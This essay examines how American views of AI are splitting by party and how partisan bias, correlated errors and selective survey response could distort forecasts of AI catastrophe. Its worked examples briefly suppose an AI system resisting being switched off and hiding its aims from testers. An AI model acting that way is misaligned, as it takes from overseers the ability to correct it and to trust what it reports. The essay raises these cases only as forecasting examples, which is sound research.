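Attitudes to AI companies have quickly split by party, except in Anthropic's case. In the Harris Poll's reputation scores, OpenAI rated one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and Axios (2026) reports that the gap has grown to 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X have also widened. Anthropic's is one point, even though the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If voters judged AI companies simply by their relations with Trump, Anthropic should by now be clearly more popular among Democrats. Perhaps few voters had followed the dispute.

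In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. This matches the trend in Pew's surveys, although people often misjudge how their own opinions have changed.

Americans' trust in a government to regulate AI depends heavily on which government it is. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,605 adults and found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. This reversal suggests that Republicans' greater trust in the United States does not reflect a general faith in regulators. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

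In an April Fox News (2026) poll that made voters choose between the parties on AI, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll from a few weeks earlier in which 33% said both parties were inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. When polls allow answers other than the two parties, nearly six in ten voters express no preference between them on AI, which suggests that sorting on this question is far from complete.

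### AI beside older disputes

Annenberg's question about Harris and Trump covered eight policy areas, so AI can be compared with issues on which voters sorted by party long ago. The gap on AI regulation was the smallest of the eight, at 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI also had the largest share of people who thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same, at 22% in each party, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the survey, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the relative lack of polarisation was "particularly striking".

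The result is less striking given the 65-point gap between the parties. AI regulation was hardly an issue in American elections before 2026, yet with two familiar names attached, it divided the parties almost as much as immigration did. Much of that division, though, comes from people preferring their own candidate on every issue.

A little arithmetic makes gaps of such different sizes easier to compare. Suppose the two parties are the same size, g is the gap between them, and p is the average share giving a certain answer. The proportion of all the variation in that answer that lies between the parties, and not within them, is

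(g/2)² / (p(1 − p)).

For Pew's seven-point gap in concern, party accounts for 0.035² / (0.525 × 0.475), or about 0.5%, of the variation in answers. The figure is about 6% for the 22-point gap on regulation and about 44% for the question about Harris and Trump. A 75-point gap gives at least 56%. So knowing someone's party is close to useless for guessing whether AI worries them, slightly useful for guessing whether they want more regulation, and very useful when the question is about politicians. Because the formula squares the gap, doubling the gap makes party account for about four times as much of the variation, so the shift from seven points to 22 matters more than it appears to.

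### Groups that nobody defined by party

Two academic projects have looked for divisions in opinion without first dividing people by party. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada for an article in Public Opinion Quarterly. They asked how AI would affect prices, jobs and product quality, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, without defining the groups in advance.

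The method produced four groups. One expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and another expected companies to use it to replace people and save money (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). These beliefs strongly predicted which policies people wanted. Optimists favoured retraining and help for workers who had to change jobs, while people who felt threatened wanted to delay or stop the job losses. Dolan says the beliefs "align closely with existing political preferences", but doesn't say how closely.

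A single survey cannot establish his further claim that attitudes are becoming polarised along party lines. Borwein and her colleagues questioned people at one point in time, so they could find a link between beliefs and politics but not whether it was growing. Their questions were also about economic winners and losers, not catastrophe.

Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, looked at more people and found much weaker divisions. They used provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, including the United States, who said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted people into 11 profiles by their social position and other values, leaving out their answers about AI, and then checked how people in each profile felt about AI.

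The profile of general outlook that people fitted explained just 0.70% of the variation in their opinions about AI. Among people who gave a view, the share calling AI good for humanity ranged from 49.1% in the least favourable profile to 62.2% in the most favourable. Support did not rise or fall steadily from secular to religious profiles. The most favourable profile was secular and individualist, but three religious ones were within two points of it, and the most liberal and cosmopolitan profile was below average. The best predictor of a person's opinion was whether they thought science and technology made the world better.

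The number of profiles and their membership depend on choices the researchers made, and their alternative groupings matched the main one only moderately. But when they rebuilt the profiles with equal numbers from every country, the differences between them still accounted for only about 1% of the variation. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

This result does not bear directly on whether voters are sorting by party, because Flanders and Nungsari left party out of their models. People can divide by party over an issue even when their values do not divide them, as Republicans and Democrats did when they swapped places on AI with no comparable change in their values. Pooling 24 countries could also hide a strong division in one of them, and the fieldwork began in 2024 and 2025, before Democrats became clearly the more worried party in America. The 0.70% is not far from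 the 0.5% that Pew's seven-point gap comes to. By this measure, Americans' unease in 2026 was about as weakly sorted by party as unease across the 24 countries was by values.

### A survey that could settle it

A party's percentage can change because its members change their minds or because people join or leave the party. Suppose that in 2023 there were 100 Republicans, 59 of them mainly concerned about AI, and 100 Democrats, 46 of them mainly concerned. If 20 of the concerned Republicans became Democrats and nobody changed their mind about AI, concern would fall to 49% among the remaining 80 Republicans and rise to 55% among the 120 Democrats, close to Pew's actual 2026 figures of 49% and 56%.

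It is very unlikely that a fifth of Republicans, all of them worried about AI, switched parties in three years. But a smaller number could account for part of the shift. Researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly to measure how much, because comparing separate samples cannot show it. Pew recruits its respondents from a standing panel, so some of the same people have probably answered its question in several years, and tracking their individual answers would be useful.

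The Annenberg surveys come closest so far, since 1,241 people took part in both rounds. Among these people, opposition to having a data centre nearby rose by 12.5 points, which confirms that people changed their minds. In the full samples, it rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so the parties moved together. Support for more regulation rose slightly in both parties, and the gap between them did not grow.

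People in the panel also held their opinions on AI loosely. Their answers about what AI would do to the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place in the ranking. Yet the share expecting a negative effect fell by only 2.4 points, well within the margin of error, because many of the individual changes cancelled out. Some people had changed their minds, and others probably had no settled view and gave a different answer on a different day. Distinguishing the two takes at least three interviews, because a real change should still be there the next time.

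The definition of a party group can change the results. In the centre's first report on the spring survey, 72% of independents wanted more regulation. In its second report, the figure for the same interviews was 61%, apparently because the analysts had started counting people who gave no party as independents. A panel meant to measure sorting should record each person's party at the first interview, keep that record, and ask again at each later interview.

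Neither round of the Annenberg surveys included a question about catastrophe. A better panel would ask for a number, such as the chance from 0 to 100 that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and would use the same wording in every round. If people who began as Republicans lowered their estimates while people who began as Democrats raised theirs, then party, or the news that goes with it, would be changing what people say about the danger. If estimates stayed the same while worried Republicans left the party, voters would be sorting by party, but party would not have changed anyone's estimate. Neither might happen, and the shift in Pew's series may be limited to unease about AI. In any of these cases, some people might still be answering out of party loyalty rather than saying what they believe.

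## Does party loyalty change what people predict?

Records of past forecasts can sometimes separate loyalty from belief, which polls rarely do. The best evidence comes from economics, where people make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learn how accurate they were. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) studied economists who answer a regular Wall Street Journal survey. Most surveys of forecasters are anonymous, but the Journal prints names, so the researchers could look up each economist's politics.

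### Economists who sign their forecasts

The researchers identified forecasters' parties from political donations, voter registration, and jobs such as a post in a president's administration. A donor counted as a Democrat or a Republican if more than 80% of their donations went to that party. The researchers left out people who had switched parties or whose records conflicted. In an earlier version of the study, presented under the same title, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) identified 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans among 233 forecasters. The later version identified the party of 122 out of more than 300, according to an article by Lakdawala.

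The figures below come from the 2023 version, which covers January 1986 to April 2023. They are average forecasts of GDP growth two quarters ahead. The last two columns give the average size of the forecasters' errors, in percentage points.

| President | Forecast: Dem. economists | Forecast: Rep. economists | Error: Dem. economists | Error: Rep. economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 2.60% | 2.64% | 1.42 | 1.50 |
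| Republican | 2.68% | 3.11% | 2.80 | 3.16 |

The two groups were 0.04 points apart under Democratic presidents and 0.44 points apart under Republican presidents (before rounding). The difference between these gaps, 0.40 points, is the estimated party effect, and it excludes any tendency of Republican economists to be more optimistic whoever is in office. Its standard error is 0.11, so chance is a poor explanation. A more refined estimate stayed between 0.37 and 0.50 points when the researchers left out presidents in turn, so the result doesn't depend on any one presidency.

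In the 2025 paper, the gap under Republican presidents is 0.3 to 0.4 points, which a client reading a single forecast would hardly notice. The gap is about 10–15% of average growth, according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?*

Lakdawala reports that Republican and Democratic economists made virtually identical forecasts under Clinton, Obama and Biden. This is more surprising than the gap between them under Republican presidents, because if the economists were simply favouring their own side, Republicans should have been gloomier than Democrats when a Democrat was in office.

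The gap in optimism between Republican and Democratic economists under Republican presidents could come from bias in either group. The 2025 paper attributes it to Republicans being more optimistic under those presidents, but in a February 2023 draft, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues described the same pattern as Democrats being less optimistic. The averages can't show which group is biased, because each president governed a different economy. The draft also cites a review of 51 experiments on partisan bias, which found liberals and conservatives equally biased on average.

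The loss of accuracy is less certain than the gap in forecasts. Republican economists' errors were 0.08 points larger than Democrats' under Democratic presidents and 0.35 points larger under Republican ones. The 0.27-point difference between those two figures has a standard error of 0.39, so it could easily be chance. Adjusting for each economist's usual accuracy and for how hard each month was to predict reduces the difference to 0.17 points but makes it statistically significant.

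Luck may also have played a part. The 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 in 2020 both hit under Republican presidents, and anyone who had forecast more growth was bound to do worse in those quarters. The same optimism would have made forecasts more accurate if there had been an unexpected boom instead.

Kay and colleagues found no party effect on forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Their evidence for this is stronger for unemployment than for inflation. In the 2023 version, the estimated effect was 0.01 points for unemployment, with a margin of error of about 0.1, and 0.10 points for inflation, with a margin of more than 0.2, so a moderate effect on inflation forecasts could have gone undetected. Republican economists did forecast higher inflation as prices rose under Biden. Gandrud and Grafström argue in *Inflated Expectations* (2015) that the party in government shapes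 the inflation forecasts of central-bank staff.

### A belief about tax cuts

Kay and colleagues explain the difference between growth forecasts and the others with a model in which economists combine new data with what they already believe. The less reliable the data, the more weight economists give to their existing beliefs. Growth is hard to forecast, so political beliefs can influence their forecasts. Inflation stayed near 2% for most of the period and the Federal Reserve often announced its plans for interest rates, so economists had less to disagree about.

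Political beliefs about tax seem to matter most. Using data on Google searches, Kay and colleagues found that Republican economists became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news. They conclude that Republican economists sincerely expect tax cuts to raise growth by more than Democratic economists do, and that favouritism towards their own party is a less plausible explanation for this optimism.

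The timing is also consistent with favouritism, because tax cuts are often in the news when a Republican president is campaigning for them, and an economist loyal to the party might be most hopeful then. The lack of pessimism under Democratic presidents is better evidence that the economists are sincere.

Economists' politics also correlate with the results they publish on tax. Columbia Business School describes research by Kogut and his team on estimates of how much top earners' taxable income responds to tax rates. Moving from the most left-wing economist's estimate to the most right-wing one lowers the best top tax rate from 77% to 60%. But an economist who concludes from the evidence that high taxes do a lot of damage also has a good reason to become a Republican. Neither study can fully separate the effect of party on beliefs from the effect of beliefs on party.

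### Analysts and chief executives

Company analysts forecast firms' earnings, and investors can check those forecasts within months. In *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, Duchin and Lee (2026) used voter records to identify 813 Democratic and 701 Republican analysts, as well as the party of the chief executives whose companies they covered. They then tested whether analysts were more pessimistic about a company when its chief executive belonged to the other party.

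They compared analysts of different parties who covered the same company in the same year, which rules out differences between companies as an explanation. They also compared the same analyst's forecasts for several companies whose chief executives belonged to different parties, which rules out differences between optimistic and pessimistic analysts.

In the first comparison, analysts from the other party forecast earnings roughly 9–10% lower, relative to the median forecast for that company and year. In the second, the same analyst's forecasts were about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower for such companies, a very small difference. The percentage probably exaggerates the effect, because it divides by the median forecast. If analysts expect a company to earn almost nothing, a disagreement of a few cents is a huge percentage. When Duchin and Lee measured the first comparison in standard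 deviations, the effect was about 0.04.

The design makes a coincidence unlikely. When a company appointed a new chief executive, analysts from the other party lowered their forecasts relative to analysts from the same party. The previous chief executive's party had no detectable effect.

Duchin and Lee also report that analysts from the other party made errors that were 12–15% larger, but the result is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. When they compared forecasts by the same analyst and included only Democrats and Republicans, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

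The estimate that party accounts for about a third of analysts' disagreement is probably much too high. The average company had only about two analysts whose party was known in a given year. If one is a Democrat and the other a Republican, the method treats every lasting difference between them as a party difference, even if one is just more cautious.

Analysts can react differently to a chief executive from the other party without knowing the executive's party. Duchin and Lee used a language model to classify what executives said on calls with analysts. When a chief executive was pessimistic about the company, analysts from the other party reacted more strongly than those who shared the executive's party. When the executive was pessimistic about the national economy, analysts from the other party reacted less strongly. The researchers think this is because analysts' politics affect how they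 already see the economy, so the same remark sounds more credible to some than to others.

Analysts also tended to move to firms where colleagues shared their politics. Each year about 11% of analysts left their employer, and those in the political minority at their firm were 2.6 percentage points more likely to leave. Of those who left, nearly 70% joined a firm where most analysts shared their party. About half would have done so by chance if equal numbers of firms leaned each way, and geography could explain some of the difference. People in the AI field also seem to choose like-minded colleagues. If a bank or research group hires mostly people who agree, its members may hear less criticism of their forecasts, even if nobody puts loyalty above evidence.

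### Paying people for correct answers

Economists and analysts can lose clients or jobs if they are often wrong, but poll respondents face no such penalty, so they can use a question about the economy to praise or criticise the president. Giving an answer that shows loyalty rather than belief is called expressive responding. Two experiments published in 2015 tested for it by giving people a reason to be accurate.

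Supporters of the president's party often tell pollsters that the economy is doing better than opponents say it is. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) ran two nationally representative surveys in which they offered some respondents money for accuracy and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. They found that both methods significantly reduced the party gap, and concluded that many people treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless something prompts them to take it literally.

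In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered small payments for correct answers and also for answering "don't know". Without the second payment, people who don't know the answer may guess in their party's favour, and researchers may mistake the guess for a belief. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real", and that people often recognise how little they know.

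Partisans may disagree more than their paid answers in these experiments suggest, because someone who distrusts official statistics might still give the official answer for a dollar. The experiments also used questions whose answers researchers could check at the time, whereas a prediction about next year's economy has no correct answer yet, and people can sincerely disagree about it. Rholes and Wabitsch list several explanations that economists have offered for party gaps in inflation expectations. Two of these, limited attention and a preference for news that supports existing beliefs, don't require anyone to be insincere.

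These results are a reason to discount the widest partisan gaps in AI polls, such as the 68-point gap on Trump's handling of AI, because people can use a question that names the president to show whose side they are on. Questions about catastrophe produced much smaller gaps, which expressive responding does not explain well, since it would normally widen them. But people can express loyalty through an answer only if they know which answer their party favours, and neither party has an obvious position on extinction. If a president told his supporters that talk of extinction was a hoax, the gap could widen within weeks without anyone changing their beliefs.

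Researchers can't pay people for a correct p(doom) because nobody knows the right answer, but they could still use the on-screen appeal that Prior and colleagues tested. A pollster could ask half the sample for the chance of extinction in the usual way and ask the other half to put politics aside first. If the party gap were smaller in the second half, some of the gap in the first half probably came from people showing party loyalty rather than reporting what they believe. Pollsters could also pay for correct answers to factual questions, such as how well AI systems did on a particular test last year.

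### Does skill with numbers make it worse?

Motivated reasoning is harder to remove than expressive responding, because people who persuade themselves of something believe what they are saying. An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues suggested that skill with numbers makes the problem worse. They gave people figures that were easy to misread. Such a table might show that 200 of 300 patients who used a skin treatment got better, compared with 80 of 100 who did not use it. More users than non-users recovered, but the users' recovery rate was lower (67% compared with 80%), so the treatment may do harm.

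Kahan and colleagues showed people the same figures as results about either a skin rash or gun control. According to the summary in Kay and colleagues' February 2023 draft, people split along political lines on the gun version and got it right less often. The most numerate did much better than average on the rash version, but on guns party made more difference to their answers. They may have accepted the easy misreading when it suited their side and done the arithmetic only when it did not.

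Later replications did not find that numeracy widens the party gap. If it did, relying on experts would be riskier, because training in statistics would help a partisan expert defend the wrong answer. Two other experiments suggest that carelessness explains part of what looks like loyalty. In one, people who scored higher on a test of analytical reasoning were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. In the other, people who had to judge headlines quickly corrected some of their mistakes once they had time to think.

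Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand object to the design of such experiments. They argue that people with different prior beliefs can respond differently to the same evidence without being biased, for example when judging whether a study is sound.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI system would resist being switched off, and Ben thinks there is a 90% chance. A new study reports that it would. Before reading the result, both think there is a 70% chance that the study is sound. They assume that a sound study always gets the right answer and that a flawed one is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is sound is now

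- for Ann, 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 32%;
- for Ben, 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 81%.

Ann and Ben have both followed the rules of probability exactly, even though Ann now appears to dismiss research she dislikes and Ben to accept whatever agrees with him. Ann has also changed her mind about the system more than Ben has. Her estimate that it would resist rises from 10% to 39%, while his rises from 90% to 98%. A researcher who recorded only their opinions of the study would miss this.

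The same problem affects older evidence about experts. In 1975, researchers sent psychology reviewers papers on the well-being of political activists and non-activists. The papers were identical except that the two groups' results were swapped. The reviewers' verdicts on publication depended partly on their own politics. Bias could explain this, but even an unbiased reviewer who already had reason to think activists were well adjusted would doubt a paper that found the opposite.

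This objection doesn't completely clear partisans of bias, because it matters where Ann got her 10% estimate. Her doubts about the study are reasonable if she based that estimate on years of technical work, but if she took it from a party leader who had no evidence, she is reasoning validly from an unfounded starting point. An experiment that measures her reaction to a single study can't distinguish between these cases. Researchers would need to measure people's beliefs before and after they learned their party's position. This may still be possible for AI catastrophe, because neither party has a settled position on how likely it is.

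### What carries over to AI catastrophe

No published study appears to compare forecasts of AI catastrophe by the forecasters' political party. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey on the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. It separates the answers of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, but not those of Democrats and Republicans. The evidence from economics is therefore only a guide to what such a comparison might find.

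According to Kay and colleagues, political beliefs matter most where the data are least reliable. Data on AI catastrophe are far less reliable than data on growth, so in this respect political beliefs should bias AI forecasts more. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the past that past events can't be used to estimate its probability. If that is right, someone's p(doom) will depend almost entirely on what they already believed.

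AI forecasters also get much less correction than the Journal's economists, who see their errors within months and publish under their own names. Even so, the economists' party affected their forecasts.

Dishonesty is also less risky for AI forecasters. *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, a working paper on the Brexit referendum, models an economist who can lie about a policy's effects to influence a vote but risks losing a reputation for honesty. An AI forecaster who exaggerates the danger to win support for regulation, or plays it down to prevent regulation, is less likely to lose that reputation, because nobody can soon prove the estimate wrong.

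In another respect, party loyalty should bias AI forecasts less than it biased growth forecasts, at least for now. Republican economists had a long-standing party belief about tax cuts that applied directly to growth. Neither party has an equivalent belief about whether AI will escape human control, and the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed differed little by party in the effects they expected from AI. Forecasters rely on their existing beliefs when the data are noisy, but this divides them by party only if the parties hold different beliefs.

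Beliefs about government might fill that gap, though it is hard to say whether they would raise or lower a forecast. A Republican forecaster who thinks regulation usually fails may have a low p(doom) if she also thinks companies will make their systems safe without it. But if she thinks only regulation could prevent a catastrophe, her distrust of regulators should raise her p(doom).

A party effect as small as the one among economists would also be hard to detect, because a 10–15% shift in someone's estimate would move a p(doom) of 5% only to about 5.5% or 5.8%. The effect could be much larger in AI than in economics, since the data are so much worse, but it would have to be many times larger to match the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament.

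Researchers could use Kay and colleagues' method to find out. Many people in the field have publicly stated a p(doom), and American donation and voter records would reveal the politics of some of them. But the method needs repeated forecasts from the same people under presidents of both parties, and most people state a p(doom) once or at irregular intervals. It also needs enough Republicans. Kay and colleagues had 56 in their 2023 version, and very few AI safety researchers are Republicans.

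Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because forecasters may sincerely expect AI to be more dangerous under one party than the other. A better test would add questions whose answers do not depend on who governs, such as whether an AI system that exists today could hide its aims from the people testing it. Republicans and Democrats with the same training and access to the same research have little reason to disagree about that. If they did disagree, and the gap widened after a president took a side, their views on policy could not easily explain it.

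## How a sorted debate would distort estimates of AI catastrophe

If opinion on AI split along party lines, published estimates of the chance of catastrophe could become less accurate even if every forecaster was honest. People might stick to what their party already believed, dismiss warnings from the other side, make the same mistakes, or stay out of the surveys that produce the averages. Researchers do not appear to have measured any of these effects in forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the worked examples use invented numbers to show how each effect works, not how large it is.

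### Weak evidence leaves people where they started

Kay and colleagues found that economists fall back on political beliefs when data are noisy, and the same reasoning applies to any forecast. Suppose someone combines a prior (their estimate before seeing new evidence) with the evidence itself. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the weight they should give to the prior is

σ² / (σ² + τ²),

where σ² is the noise in the evidence and τ² is the spread of the prior, which is larger the less sure they were to begin with. The evidence gets the remaining weight.

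The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which 50% is 0 and small probabilities are large negative numbers. Suppose members of one party start at −4 (about 2%) and members of the other at −1 (about 27%), with τ² = 1 for both. They all read the same research, which by itself supports an estimate of −2.5 (about 8%).

| Noise in the evidence (σ²) | Weight on the prior | Less worried party ends at | More worried party ends at |
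|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2% | 21% |

With the more precise evidence, the less worried party's estimate is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × (−2.5) = −2.8, or about 6%. With the noisier evidence, the parties end up 19 percentage points apart instead of four, although both followed the same rule.

More research would bring the two parties' estimates closer together, but slowly. Averaging n independent studies divides the noise variance by n, so it would take 16 studies with σ² = 4 to match a single study with σ² = 0.25. Party leaders could also make their supporters surer than they should be. If that lowered τ² to 0.25, the noisy evidence would leave the two parties at about 2% and 25%, almost where they began.

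### Warnings from the other side

A warning is informative only if the source would be less likely to give it when there is no danger. Suppose an honest source warns 90% of the time when a danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not. The warning is then nine times likelier if the danger is real, and a listener who gave the danger a 5% probability before the warning should raise it to 32%.

Now suppose the listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the source's politics would lead it to warn whatever the evidence. The chance of hearing a warning is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if the danger is real and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 if it is not. Because these chances are so close, a warning raises the listener's estimate that the danger is real from 5% to only about 6%.

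If the same source said there was no danger, however, the listener should take that very seriously. Only an honest source would say it, so the statement still counts as nine-to-one evidence and lowers the listener's estimate from 5% to about 0.6%. For the same reason, an ally of the White House who warns about losing control of AI should be more persuasive than a safety campaigner who says the same thing.

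It is correct to discount a biased source, but people may tend to overestimate the bias. *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* describes a survey that asked people to predict how differently psychology research treats conservatives and liberals. On average, they got the direction right but overstated the difference on both measures (0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.21 on one, and 0.45 instead of 0.33 on the other). If the source in the example had only a 40% chance of warning regardless, the listener should have ended at about 10%, not 6%.

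Experiments on other subjects confirm that people discount sources for political reasons, though by less than the listener in the example. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief fell by 1.20 points among people who had read nothing beforehand and by 0.86 among those who had read the warning, which is a 28% smaller drop. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly. In the transcripts, people who had read the warning wrote more and argued more, so they were not simply ignoring ChatGPT.

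In the example, the warning lost about 97% of its effect on the listener. But ChatGPT gave reasons that people could judge on their merits. An expert who only states a p(doom) gives people nothing to check except the expert's reputation, so they may discount the estimate more heavily.

Sorting could also make people trust their own side too much. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people turned to others who shared their politics for help with a task unrelated to politics, even when someone else was more accurate. If voters do the same with AI, they may listen to their own party's experts, whether or not those are the best ones.

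### A hundred forecasters who count as three

Averaging many forecasts works because individual mistakes cancel, but they cancel only if they are at least partly independent. If every forecaster's errors vary by the same amount, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then N forecasters are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to a 1965 work on survey sampling by Leslie Kish. With ρ = 0.3, which is an invented figure for AI forecasters, 100 forecasters count as 100/30.7, or about three.

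Recruiting more people barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that when ρ = 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent members.

Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10% and each forecaster's typical error is 1 on the log-odds scale. The average of 100 independent forecasters would typically be off by 0.1, which could turn 10% into 11%. If their errors were correlated at ρ = 0.3, the average would typically be off by about 0.55, which could turn 10% into 16%. A researcher who still treated the forecasters as independent would report a margin of error more than five times too narrow.

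Partisan news could be one source of correlated errors. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, grouped by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles and 24.9% of left-leaning outlets', and both groups emphasised the subject more than centrist outlets did. The right-leaning outlets' examples included AI misrepresenting America's founding fathers. People who follow the same outlets will hear about the same dangers and miss the same ones, though the comparison does not show that readers' forecasts differ.

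Asking several chatbots for their estimates would not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites findings that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is higher among more capable models.

### Who gets counted

Surveys can also mislead when all respondents report their own opinions accurately. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts. Half are worried and put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and half are unworried and put it at 2%. A worried organiser invites people mostly from her own circle. Worried experts are keener to reply, and some unworried respondents skip the question about catastrophe because they don't want to offend colleagues.

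| Stage | Worried experts | Unworried experts | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the field | 500 | 500 | 11% |
| Invited | 300 | 100 | 15.5% |
| Replied | 120 | 20 | 17.4% |
| Answered the question on catastrophe | 120 | 15 | 18% |

If the sizes of the two groups were swapped, as they might be in a survey run by an AI company whose staff thought warnings were unwelcome, the average would be 4%. The respondents to both surveys would come from the same field and answer honestly.

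The choice of whom to count as an expert can already move the average estimate, because people who knew more about safety research tended to be more worried in Field's survey. Party loyalty would distort the average further if AI safety came to look like a Democratic cause. Republicans might then ignore invitations from safety organisations, and Democrats who thought the danger was small might not tell their friends.

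Pollsters usually correct for missing people by giving extra weight to members of the same group who did answer. In the example, 15 unworried experts would stand for 500. This correction works if those who didn't answer think like the 15, but the people most reluctant to answer may well hold the most unpopular opinions.

### Loyalty can raise or lower the number

Party loyalty could lead people to exaggerate the danger or to deny it. If a president is close to AI companies, his opponents may find a high estimate appealing and his supporters a low one. If he then demanded that companies shut down a dangerous system, his supporters might give higher estimates. Both parties could also be too optimistic, for example because both want America to stay ahead of China and would rather not think that the race itself is dangerous.

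Averaging the two parties' estimates therefore does not reliably correct the distortion. The last column gives the squared error of the average, in squared percentage points, assuming the true probability is 10%.

| The parties' errors | Party A | Party B | Average | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite and similar in size | 16% | 5% | 10.5% | 0.25 |
| Opposite but unequal | 30% | 8% | 19% | 81 |
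| In the same direction | 5% | 3% | 4% | 36 |

Averaging the two parties' estimates works very well when their errors are in opposite directions and of similar size. When the errors are in opposite directions but unequal, the average is much worse than Party B's estimate alone. When both estimates are too low, the average is worse than Party A's alone.

The squared error of an average always equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance, which explains the last column. When the errors are unequal, that gives 202 − 121 = 81. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the average better, because people who disagree more usually also make larger individual errors. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined decades of economists' forecasts collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found that the average forecast tended to be further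 off when the economists disagreed more.

The average forecast beat most of the individual economists less often than its reputation suggests, in under 70% of nearly 10,000 cases. The average of simulated forecasters with no bias did so almost every time, so real economists evidently share errors that averaging does not remove.

Still, averaging is usually better than picking one forecaster without knowing who is most accurate. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than that of a member chosen at random. By that standard the average in the unequal case is wise, since its squared error is 81 and a randomly chosen party's would be 202 on average. Party B's estimate is better still, but nobody would know in advance to trust Party B. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median forecast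 was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual performance across all the resolved questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

### When forecasters ought to disagree

Some disagreement between the parties would be no error at all, because forecasters may expect different policies. If L is the event that Congress passes a strict law on testing AI systems, then

P(catastrophe) = P(L) × P(catastrophe if L) + (1 − P(L)) × P(catastrophe if not L).

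Suppose Ann and Ben both think the chance of catastrophe is 4% if Congress passes an AI safety law and 14% if it doesn't. Ann thinks the law has an 80% chance of passing, and Ben thinks it has a 20% chance. Ann's overall estimate is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%, and Ben's is 12%. Ben's estimate is twice Ann's only because they disagree about what Congress will do. A survey that collected only their p(doom) would make this look like a disagreement about AI.

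Conditional questions can reveal this. A researcher would ask each of them for the chance that the law passes, the chance of catastrophe if it passes and the chance of catastrophe if it fails. She could then apply the same chance of passing, say 50%, to both sets of answers, and each would give a 9% chance of catastrophe.

The same questions can also reveal a disagreement that doesn't show in the overall estimates. Suppose two other forecasters both give 8%, and both think the law has a 50% chance of passing. One thinks the risk is 2% with the law and 14% without it. The other thinks it is 8% either way, because she expects regulators to achieve nothing. If such answers followed party lines, the parties would disagree about whether regulation works, even though their p(doom)s matched.

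Conditional questions can make a helpful law look harmful, because Congress is much more likely to pass it if AI is obviously dangerous. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, in which case the law cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. Otherwise, the law cuts it from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose also that the law has an 80% chance of passing if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is not. A careful forecaster would then put the chance of catastrophe at about 10% if the law passes and 3% if it does not, because its passage is evidence that AI is dangerous. The researcher can reduce this problem by also specifying what people will have learned about AI by the time Congress votes.

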